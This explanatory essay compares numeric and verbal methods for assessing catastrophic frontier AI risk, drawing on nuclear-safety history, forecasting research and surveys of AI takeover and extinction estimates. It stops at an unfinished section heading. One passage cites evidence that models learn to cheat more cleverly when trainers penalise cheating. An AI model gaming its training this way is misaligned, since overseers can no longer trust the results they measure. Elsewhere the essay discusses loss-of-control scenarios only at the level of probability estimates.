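# Quantitative versus qualitative risk assessment for frontier AI

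## Three ways to state a risk

Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong with a product or activity, how likely that is, and how bad it would be. Engineers developed its numerical methods for nuclear reactors and aircraft in the mid-twentieth century. Companies and governments now want something comparable for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which write software, plan long tasks and answer technical questions in most fields. Assessors worry most about catastrophic harms from AI help with biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, and from systems that escape human control.

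*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the wider process that includes risk assessment. An organization decides what it is examining and how much risk it will accept, then looks for things that might go wrong and works out their likelihood and consequences. It compares the result with its limit and takes measures until the risk falls within that limit. Specialists disagree about how to express likelihood and consequences. Some want numbers, while others prefer descriptions in words or ranked categories such as low, medium and high, because they doubt that the evidence on frontier AI can support anything more precise.

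### The three questions

Specialists have had trouble agreeing on what "risk" means. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that the newly formed Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define the word. After four years, the committee gave up and suggested that authors each choose a definition and explain it clearly.

A widely cited definition had by then appeared in the first issue of the society's journal. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each set of answers forms a triplet of a scenario *s*, its likelihood *p* and its consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole list of triplets:

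R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

Kaplan illustrates one triplet with a fire or explosion as the scenario, a likelihood of 0.01%, and consequences of $100,000, two injuries, environmental problems and embarrassment. No analyst can list every scenario, so Kaplan and Garrick add an entry for everything the analyst has not thought of, and ask what evidence bears on its probability too.

Kaplan and Garrick also prefer to define risk as "probability *and* consequence" rather than use the popular formula, probability *times* consequence. Multiplying each probability by its harm and adding up the products gives the expected harm, an average over all possible outcomes that is useful but discards information. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of a million deaths has an expected harm of one death a year, the same as an activity that kills exactly one person every year, but few people would treat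 these as the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick therefore keep the whole distribution as a curve, which shows the probability of at least that much damage for each level of damage.

Official definitions are looser. Ziosi and colleagues contrast two international standards. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so it counts opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. They favor the narrower Guide 51 wording for frontier AI, where protecting life is the main aim. The EU AI Act is close to Guide 51. Its Article 3(2) defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, without specifying how to combine them. None of these definitions is enough to measure a risk without a stated period and set of conditions. A chemical plant poses more risk over forty years than over a day, and more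 without working alarms than with them. A usable definition of risk therefore covers what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, over a stated period and under stated conditions.

### Hazard and harm

Kaplan and Garrick use an ocean crossing to distinguish risk from hazard. The ocean is a hazard, meaning a source of danger. The risk of crossing it is great in a rowing boat and small on a liner, though the hazard is the same.

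In frontier AI, the hazard is what a model can do, and the harm is the damage that results in the world. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe a model's capabilities as sources of risk, not risks in themselves. For a model that can find software flaws to cause a hospital to lose its patient records, someone must want to attack and get past the model's safeguards, the hospital must have left the flaw unrepaired, and its staff must fail to notice the intrusion in time. A higher score on a test of hacking skill shows that the hazard has grown, but not how much the harm will grow, since attackers may not use the model and defenders may use it first.

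The same distinction separates two kinds of limit. A capability threshold describes an ability that triggers required safeguards once a system has it, such as the ability to give a novice "meaningful uplift" (substantial extra help) toward a biological weapon. AI developers have published safety frameworks built on such thresholds, with responses ranging from tighter information security to a pause in deployment. A risk threshold limits the likelihood or expected amount of harm. For example, a hypothetical rule might say that no system may add more than a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an event that kills a thousand people.

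Two developers could release identical models, one to the public and one to a few vetted laboratories. Both models would cross the same capability threshold, but perhaps only the public one would cross the risk threshold. Testers can check a capability threshold by examining the model, but to check a risk threshold they also have to estimate how people will behave once it is released.

Some rules mix the two forms. California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, concerns risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, as Jackson and colleagues summarize it. This definition gives numbers for the harm but only the word "plausibly" for the likelihood.

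### Words, ranks and numbers

An assessor can state a misuse risk, such as criminals using an AI system to break into hospital networks, lock the patient records and demand a ransom, in three ways.

A qualitative assessment describes risk in words, using scenarios, arguments or categories that have no numeric meaning. It might read: "Criminals with little training could use the system to find an exposed server and write malware. Large hospitals would probably stop most attempts, but small ones often lack security staff, and an attack there could delay urgent care for days."

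A semi-quantitative assessment places the same risk on ranked scales. The assessor gives it 3 out of 5 for likelihood ("possible") and 4 out of 5 for severity ("major"), and perhaps an overall rating of "high". Unless the ranks correspond to numeric ranges, a likelihood of 3 means only that the risk is more likely than one rated 2 and less likely than one rated 4.

A quantitative assessment states likelihood and harm as numbers with units. For example, an assessment with invented figures might state that, in the year after release, the system will lead to 200 attacks on American hospitals that would not otherwise have happened, that one in twenty will succeed, and that each success will cost $5 million on average. The expected harm is then 200 attacks a year × 0.05 successes per attack × $5 million per success, or $50 million a year. The multiplication is valid because the units for attacks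 and successes cancel, leaving dollars per year.

Ranks cannot be meaningfully multiplied, although many assessors do so. Suppose an attack on a power grid scores 2 for likelihood and 5 for severity, and a wave of email fraud scores 3 and 4. The products are 10 and 12, so the fraud appears worse. If the five severity levels are relabelled 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which preserves their order, the products become 32 and 24, and the grid attack appears worse although neither risk has changed. Ranks can show only order along a single scale, such as which of two outcomes is more severe.

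Words are even less useful for combining risks. An assessor who describes ten scenarios as "unlikely" has no rule for working out how likely it is that at least one will happen. If "unlikely" means a 5% chance for each and the scenarios are independent, that probability is about 40%.

Measuring harm numerically requires a unit, and some harms have no obvious one. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that money is a natural measure of harm to the right to property but not of harm to freedom of expression or the rule of law. Courts do sometimes set a price, as when one EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully sent abroad. For rights without an accepted price, Gasiola and colleagues propose ranking severity instead, by how far a system interferes with the right. Kaplan and Garrick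 allow the consequence to have several components, so an assessor can list deaths and dollars separately and needs to convert between them only to produce a single total.

A numeric risk claim can be incomplete even if it has a unit. It needs five things before anyone can compare it with another claim or check it later.

| Element | Question | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What exactly happens? | A successful ransom attack that would not have taken place without the AI system |
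| Period | Over what time? | Twelve months from release |
| Population | Among whom, or across how many uses? | All hospitals in the United States |
| Conditions | With what access, safeguards and defenses? | Public access, the developer's safeguards at launch, hospital defenses unchanged |
| Range | How far off could the estimate be? | $5 million to $400 million in total yearly cost |

The range in the last row is a 90% interval, which means the estimator believes it has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Leaving out any of the other elements can change the figure just as much. Ten successful attacks a year is ten times the rate of ten in a decade, and the same model with strict customer checks might lead to one attack or none.

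### What a probability refers to

The event is the easiest of the five elements to leave vague, because a percentage sounds complete without it. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of a forecast of a 40% chance of rain. If the forecaster means that it rained on 40% of similar days, the chance of rain by evening is 40%. If she means that the chance is 40% at any given moment, rain at some point before evening is close to certain.

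Gasiola and colleagues then apply the point to the AI Act. A harm may be very unlikely in any one interaction with an AI system but far more likely to happen to someone over a year, because the small chances accumulate across users and time. In a hypothetical case where one conversation in a million causes a certain harm and users hold ten million independent conversations a year, the chance per conversation is 0.0001%. The chance of at least one such harm in the year is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, which is more than 99.99%, and the expected number of cases is ten. Both probabilities describe the same system correctly, but the choice between them matters in law because the Act's obligations grow with the assessed risk and providers make some of the assessments themselves. They call picking the flattering interpretation "risk hacking".

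Even when the event is fixed, a probability can be read as a frequency or as a degree of belief. A frequency is the share of cases in which something happens over many repetitions, which an observer could in principle count. A degree of belief is how confident someone is, given the evidence, and it applies equally to an event that can happen only once. Kaplan and Garrick connect the two with a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Someone who calls an event 63.2% probable claims to be as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. Gasiola and colleagues note that a strict frequentist may assign a probability of zero to an event that has never occurred, while a Bayesian, who starts from a prior belief and revises it as evidence arrives, will give it some positive value. Kaplan thought the most useful form combined the two, with a statement of belief about the value of a frequency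 that nobody has yet measured. The hospital estimate has this form, since the one-in-twenty success rate is a frequency and an interval around it would express the estimator's confidence.

### The dispute in September 2026

These distinctions were mostly a specialists' concern until September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI developer Anthropic with a public warning about the technology. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, then wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reported that he was speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, and that he later described the risk from today's models as low. The summary printed above the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) shortened the period to "this decade", little more than three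 years, although the article itself gives the next decade. Reporters also had to explain "p(doom)", the informal name for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, found that some people use it to mean extinction, and others the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control.

Not everyone who objects to such figures objects to numbers in general. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, support quantitative forecasts in general but object to basing public policy on probabilities of extinction. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI and now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that she wants claims that someone could disprove. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond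 P(doom) for AI Risk*, considers probability the wrong tool for existential AI risk, where uncertainty comes more from ignorance than from randomness, and proposes other mathematical measures of uncertainty. Lohn also co-wrote, with Jackson and colleagues, the workshop paper that calls for quantitative models of AI misuse.

Demand for numbers comes largely from people concerned with setting and enforcing limits. The EU, California and the commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul all call for assessments of large-scale risk but leave the method mostly open, according to Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts. They want models that estimate, for instance, the probability that a system will cause more than a given amount of harm within a given time. Forecasters also want numbers. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replying to Narayanan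 and Kapoor in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, argues that stated probabilities let people check afterwards whose predictions were accurate.

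## Arguments for stating a number

People who refuse to put a probability on an AI catastrophe still have to decide whether to release a model, delay it or pay for stronger safeguards. Advocates of numbers argue that each choice commits the decision-maker to some view of the probability. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) make this point about foreign policy in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, writing that nobody can logically support a high-stakes decision without believing that success is likely enough for the expected benefits to outweigh the expected costs.

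### The probability behind a decision

Simple arithmetic shows what a choice implies. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent part of a possible loss L. Let p be the probability of the loss without the precaution, and r the share of that probability that the precaution removes. The precaution then lowers the expected loss by p × r × L. It is worth its cost when p × r × L is greater than C, or:

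p > C / (L × r)

The break-even probability is the chance of a loss at which reducing the risk is just worth the cost. Suppose a developer could delay a model at a cost of $2 billion, and the delay would halve the chance that the model causes a $1 trillion loss. The break-even probability is $2 billion / ($1 trillion × 0.5), or 0.4%. If the chance of the loss is 1%, the delay prevents $5 billion in expected harm. If it is 0.1%, the delay prevents only $500 million and isn't worth the money. A developer that accepts these figures and releases on schedule is acting as though the chance were below 0.4%, even if its executives say that nobody can estimate it.

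But a decision to delay implies only a lower bound on p. Someone who orders the delay might put the chance of disaster at 0.5% or 50%. A refusal is also hard to interpret, because it depends on C, L and r as well as p. If competitors would release a similar model anyway, the delay might remove only 1% of the risk, and the break-even probability would rise to 20%. An executive who believed the chance was 10% could then still reject the delay. The formula also assumes that people decide by weighing expected costs against expected benefits. Someone who thinks that no company may impose such a risk on the public without the public's consent would reject that assumption.

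The formula is still useful for narrowing a dispute. Two advisers who put the chance at 3% and 7% can stop arguing, since the delay is worthwhile at either figure. They can instead look for evidence that the chance might be below 0.4%, though that evidence must come from outside the formula.

SaferAI, an organization that rates AI companies' risk management, applies similar reasoning to capability thresholds. Its researchers argue in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that a company that sets a threshold has already chosen how much risk it will tolerate, whether or not it realizes this. They describe a disagreement they often encounter. One person thinks a set of safeguards is too weak because an attack that kills more than a million people would still be quite likely. The other puts the chance at about 5% and accepts it, because inaction seems at least as risky. More tests of the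 model would not settle this, since they disagree about both how likely the attack is and how much risk is acceptable.

### Assumptions that others can check

SaferAI's researchers also argue that a threshold published without a justification feels arbitrary and gives critics nothing to challenge. If a company publishes an estimate along with its inputs, critics can dispute each input. The researchers cite a precedent from nuclear power, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, usually known as WASH-1400. It was the first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear reactors, estimating how often accident sequences would occur and how much harm they would do.

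Earlier attempts to estimate the risk of a reactor accident had gone badly. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a 1957 government report that estimated a worst-case accident would kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. In the mid-1960s the AEC obtained two calculated estimates. Under one, a major accident could happen every 500 years of reactor operation. The other put the odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The regulatory staff concluded that the estimates were useless.

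Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, began the new study in 1972 with Saul Levine of the AEC. Their main tool was the fault tree, a diagram that starts from a failure and works backward through the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. Suppose a cooling system has two pumps and each fails once in 100 attempts to start. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If the pumps also share a power supply that fails once in 1,000 attempts, the system fails about once in 900. A reviewer who sees a fault tree that omits the power supply can ask about it, but a reviewer who reads only that "the cooling system is highly reliable" has no way to find the omission.

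The calculations surprised the people who made them. In May 1973, before doing much fault-tree work, Rasmussen gave the AEC a rough estimate of one in a million for the probability of a serious meltdown. By August 1974 his team's draft put the overall accident probability at one in 17,000. Most of the risk came from small pipe breaks, human error and single causes that could disable several systems at once, rather than from the catastrophic failures that regulators had concentrated on.

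Strong criticism of the published study led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had replaced the AEC as regulator, to appoint a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group praised the fault-tree method but could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It believed the study greatly understated the margins of error, partly because data were scarce and partly because the team could not quantify common causes of failure. In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement that withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary. The commission no longer regarded the estimate of overall reactor risk as reliable.

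The rejection was only partial. The same statement supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulation, and the NRC told a correspondent that it had accepted the Lewis group's report but had not withdrawn support for WASH-1400. About two months later, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history of the project, notes that Rasmussen's team had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as significant contributors to meltdown risk, and both played a part in the accident. Blue-ribbon commissions that investigated the accident called for more risk assessment.

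SaferAI's researchers conclude that poor first estimates can start a useful cycle of criticism and improvement. The history supports this, since reviewers found specific faults and the method survived them. But numbers did not make the study easy to check. The Lewis group complained that unclear writing made the reasoning hard to follow and had crippled many attempts at peer review, and that Rasmussen's staff had evaded some valid criticisms. Parts of the study also held up better than its total. The commission disowned the overall risk figure, while the list of likely accident sequences proved useful at Three Mile Island. The team could have drawn up much of that list without announcing a total, but it needed rough figures for each sequence to know which mattered most.

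Bartel (2016) recounts in *WASH-1400* that NASA adopted fault trees in the 1960s and later began to back away from them because the resulting numbers were so uncertain. Reactor engineers at least had some failure records for pumps and valves, but Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) concede in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which sets out SaferAI's method, that there is still little data on harms directly linked to AI.

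### Comparisons and limits

If risks are expressed in the same units, an assessor can compare unlike ones. An official can weigh an AI system that adds 20 expected deaths a year against a chemical plant that adds two, but cannot easily compare one agency's "moderate" with another's "low". Murray and colleagues argue that numbers also let authorities set limits and enforce them. Their example is the US aviation regulator's rule that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. SaferAI's researchers think regulators would find it easier to set a tolerable level of risk than to keep rewriting capability thresholds as the technology changes.

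Comparisons with everyday risks damaged WASH-1400 most. Wellock writes that an AEC commissioner who liked the study's publicity value added a section comparing reactors with cars, aircraft and other everyday dangers, and that this section became the executive summary. According to the press release, nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities. Analysts knew the risks of flying from long experience, while the reactor figures came from a model with large and poorly understood errors. Putting the two on one chart made them look equally reliable. After the Lewis review, the commission told its staff never to use the study's overall results in such comparisons without stating how uncertain they were. Staff could still use the estimates to compare reactor designs if they took the criticisms into account.

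Limits have a similar weakness, because a company that must get below a number has a reason to calculate a low one. During an earlier dispute over reactors that fail to shut down in an emergency, General Electric claimed odds of less than one in 400 trillion. Independent experts in three countries put the odds between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". Still, because the company had stated a number, he could say why it was absurd, which would have been harder if it had only called the failure "not credible".

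### Claims that can turn out wrong

Many frontier AI frameworks rely on phrases such as "significant uplift". Murray and colleagues object that a forecast containing the word "significantly" is much harder to prove false than one containing a number. If a risk model predicts that AI will increase the yearly damage from some kind of attack tenfold, and the damage stays level, the modelers know to look for an error. If they predicted a "significant" increase, they can decide afterwards that they meant a small rise, or one hidden by other trends. Heidy Khlaaf similarly demands claims that someone could disprove.

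A number doesn't guarantee a fair test, though. If attacks fail to rise tenfold, the forecaster can say that hospitals improved their defenses or that criminals were slow to adopt the new tools, and may be right. Probabilities are even harder to refute. If an event happens after someone gave it a 5% chance, that doesn't show the forecast was wrong. Friedman and colleagues make the same point about a 70% election forecast, and say that only a large set of forecasts can show whether events called 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

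For very rare events, nobody may ever collect enough outcomes to check a stated probability. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each logs a billion hours in about 33 years, so the aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour can at least be checked. AEC staff once proposed that no single type of severe reactor accident should have a probability above one in ten million. Wellock calls goals like this unverifiable. If the figure is read as a yearly probability per reactor, 1,000 reactors would have to run for about 30,000 years without such an accident before the record alone could establish it with 95% confidence. A forecast of AI extinction is even harder to check, because no one would be left to record the outcome if extinction happened.

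A claim made in words can also be tested if it specifies the event, the period and the conditions. "No one will use this model to shut down a power grid before 2028" contains no probability, but one such shutdown would disprove it. Numbers help because a unit forces the writer to specify some of these details, and because they leave less room to reinterpret the size of an effect afterwards.

### What "likely" means to different readers

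Vague words can also mislead decision-makers before anyone checks a forecast. Friedman and colleagues recall that, before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed on about a 30% chance of success. Their written advice to President Kennedy said the plan had "a fair chance". The general who drafted it thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favorable.

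In March 1951, US intelligence agencies reported that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the report, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent said 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. When Kent asked his fellow board members, their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20, so they had agreed on the wording while disagreeing about whether an attack was likely.

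Kent had informally polled a few colleagues. For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark collected questionnaires from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials. They gave a percentage for each of 41 expressions, out of context, or marked that no number fitted. Wark counted an expression as agreed if at least 70% of respondents came within ten points of the most common answer, and only 16 qualified. "Probably" was one of them, with 90% of analysts within ten points of 75%. "Possibly" and "serious possibility" both failed, and only 49% of analysts came within ten points of the most common answer for "serious possibility". Policy officials tended to read phrases as weaker than analysts did. For "highly likely", the most common answer was 90% among analysts and 80% among officials.

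Wark also asked about words for amounts, and 34% of respondents thought "significant", as in "a significant portion", had no measurable meaning. Those who gave a figure most often chose 20% to 50%. Readers of a rule against "significant" help for bioweapon makers would have to agree on the meaning of a word that trained analysts could not agree on, in a field with less shared practice to guide them. Wark distributed the survey informally and could not rule out that offices had discussed their answers. People who dislike attaching numbers to words may also have thrown the questionnaire away.

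Writers could keep words like "probable" and define them. Kent tried this with a table of five terms, in which "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about six. Colleagues he called "poets" thought the scheme gave language a false exactness, and he admitted that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully an analyst wrote. Terms defined this way are close to numbers and draw much the same objections. Numbers, however, remove only the vagueness about how likely an event is, and people still use p(doom) to mean different things.

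### How much detail a forecast can carry

Kent had started with eleven terms but cut them to five because the distinctions seemed "unjustifiably sharp" for the analysts' evidence. Many people raise the same objection to percentages. Friedman and colleagues tested this objection with records from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers gave numeric probabilities for events such as a North Korean nuclear test before a certain date. The researchers included only volunteers who had made at least 25 forecasts in a year, which left 1,832 people, 380 questions and 888,328 forecasts.

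They scored accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, where lower is better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event occurs and 0.36 if it doesn't. Then they imitated vaguer language by dividing the scale from 0 to 100% into categories and moving every forecast to the middle of its category. With three equal categories, for low, medium and high, forecasts of 70% and 95% both become 83.3%. If forecasters can't tell 70% from 95%, this rounding should not worsen their scores, and it could improve them by restraining overconfidence.

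Rounding usually did make them worse. The table gives the median increase in error.

| Forecasters | Seven ranges in 2015 US intelligence guidelines | Seven equal ranges | Three equal ranges | Two equal ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.9% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

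The superforecasters, the most accurate 2% of participants in each year, lost the most accuracy when their forecasts were rounded. Education and mathematical skill did little to predict who could use fine distinctions, but an hour of randomly assigned training in probability helped.

These results are evidence against using "low, medium and high", but they don't support unlimited detail. Using seven well-chosen verbal ranges reduced the typical forecaster's accuracy by less than 1%. On average, superforecasters could reliably use about eleven categories, the number Kent rejected, and the tournament provides no evidence that anyone can tell a 37% chance from a 38% one.

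Forecasts of AI catastrophe differ from these in two important ways. The average tournament forecast came 76 days before its question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say they cannot draw conclusions from their data about forecasts several years ahead. The organizers could also identify superforecasters because hundreds of questions resolved, which gave everyone a track record. No one has a comparable record on events that have never happened, so an official cannot tell whose fine distinctions between probabilities to trust.

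Friedman told the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision improved accuracy especially for very rare events. The published figures support this for superforecasters, whose median error rose by 32% when the researchers rounded their forecasts between 0 and 14% to 7%. For participants as a whole, the same rounding reduced the median error by 0.5%, or by 7.5% under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes severely.

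Even the superforecasters' results are not evidence of accuracy at the very low probabilities that matter most for catastrophes. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance receives a Brier score of 0.0001, and one who gave it 0.001% scores almost exactly zero. A few hundred questions are too few to tell such forecasters apart, even though their estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. The finest scale that Friedman and colleagues discuss uses whole percentages, so it has no step between 0 and 1% for the 0.4% on which the decision about the $2 billion delay depends.

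## Whether a probability of AI catastrophe can be justified

A developer weighing the $2 billion delay needs to know whether the chance of catastrophe is above or below 0.4%. Many people offer estimates, but the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, doubt that anyone can justify one. When they reissued the essay in autumn 2026, after such figures had spread into public debate, they wrote that the new estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones.

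Narayanan and Kapoor ask how a forecaster could justify a probability to a skeptic. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking for evidence. They think a forecaster can reply only by citing past cases, deducing the probability from a theory, or asking the skeptic to trust the forecaster's judgment. For human extinction from AI, they argue, there are no comparable cases and no adequate theory, forecasters' judgments differ widely, and nobody can measure whose judgment to trust. They also think the estimates are probably too high.

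They object only to governments relying on such figures, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification. They accept extinction forecasts as academic work or as help for private decision-makers, and Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey that collects numeric forecasts.

### Past cases and theory

Most risk estimates come from a reference class, the set of past cases from which an analyst infers how often something will happen. An insurer pricing a driver's policy looks at accidents among similar drivers. No rule determines the correct class, but the choice matters little for car accidents, where Narayanan and Kapoor suppose it might change the estimate by 20%. The choice is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could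 count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes for extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reject them all because none bears on the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They concede that this forecast differs from others only in degree. The choice of reference class then depends largely on how unlike the past a forecaster expects AI to be. A forecaster who regards AI as one more powerful technology can use past technologies, none of which caused human extinction, but one who expects machines that outthink people will consider them irrelevant.

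Theory can sometimes substitute for past cases in estimating a probability. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests, with some assumptions from physics, show how much energy it would take to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. Scientists can combine the two to estimate the probability of an impact that large.

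Human conduct doesn't extrapolate as well. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, uses a data set of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the share of attacks that kill at least a given number of people falls along a regular line as that number rises. Extending the line to the whole human race gives a three-in-a-billion chance that terrorism causes extinction in the next 50 years. The blogger warns against taking this figure seriously, because the line holds over about three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers seven more. A slight downward bend would make the figure at least a thousand times smaller, and the slope changed a good deal during the period. A similar exercise for AI would have far fewer deaths to work from, all of them caused by today's systems.

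Theoretical work on AI has mostly addressed timing. Several researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, and by assuming how much the brain uses. Narayanan and Kapoor find these assumptions far shakier than those in asteroid models. Knowing when human-level AI will arrive would also not settle whether people will lose control of it.

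Another objection came from a reader of the essay, who concluded that probabilities are useless for AI catastrophe. An astronomer can state the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes, then ask how much a deflection mission would reduce it. But AI exists only because people build it, so every probability of an AI catastrophe depends on assumptions about what people will do, including how hard companies work to keep their products under control.

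A forecaster can give a probability of AI catastrophe and state the assumptions behind it. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, hopes that they will do better. His evidence includes models that learn to cheat more cleverly when their trainers penalize cheating. This is a reason for concern about that scenario, but it would fit a 10% chance about as well as a 50% one.

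### Guesses that differ a hundredfold

Without cases or theory, a forecaster has to rely on judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, organized it. Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, counts 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts. In four stages between June and October, they estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, with incentives to forecast accurately and to persuade one another.

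| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe from an AI expert at the 75th percentile and a superforecaster at the 25th differ by a factor of at least 100, even after the two groups spent months trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found only speculation that anyone might offer, such as an AI that cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and no quantitative models.

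The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds. The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. According to its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the skeptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

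The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up with the same sample, the researchers first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked people to fill in "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. The blogger titotal attributes the difference to anchoring, the tendency to give answers close to numbers one has just seen. Asking for a percentage may raise answers just as the lightning example lowers them, so neither result shows what these people really believed. Experts might be more consistent, but an individual forecaster's estimates can also vary widely. In comments on a set of estimates by the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024), one forecaster admitted to swinging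 between 0.2% and 20% and considered taking the geometric average, 2%.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, draws the same conclusion as Narayanan and Kapoor. Predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", she writes in a passage quoted in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). As an example, the article compares a 30.5% estimate from nine forecasters with the superforecasters' 0.38%. This overstates the disagreement, because the higher figure is for the death of most of humanity by 2200 and the lower one is for extinction by 2100. Still, a hundredfold spread on a single question means that many forecasters must be far off, though it doesn't show which ones, or whether the risk is nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

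Newer surveys have mostly covered outcomes less severe than extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a LEAP survey from May and June 2026 on the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people. The median expert's estimate for 2050 was five times higher if AI progress was rapid than if it was slow. The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave that a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%.

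The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests a far more alarmed set of experts, who judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the time frame as by 2030 and reports that 272 experts rated the risks anonymously over three rounds in late 2025. If each of the 18 risks had exactly a 10% chance and all were independent, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely. The risks overlap, so the probability implied by these answers is lower. The study counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms as catastrophic, whereas the LEAP question had no equivalent of the collapse of democratic norms. Both surveys report expert opinion, but a minister who read only one would form a very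 different view depending on which it was.

### Whether anyone can measure skill at rare events

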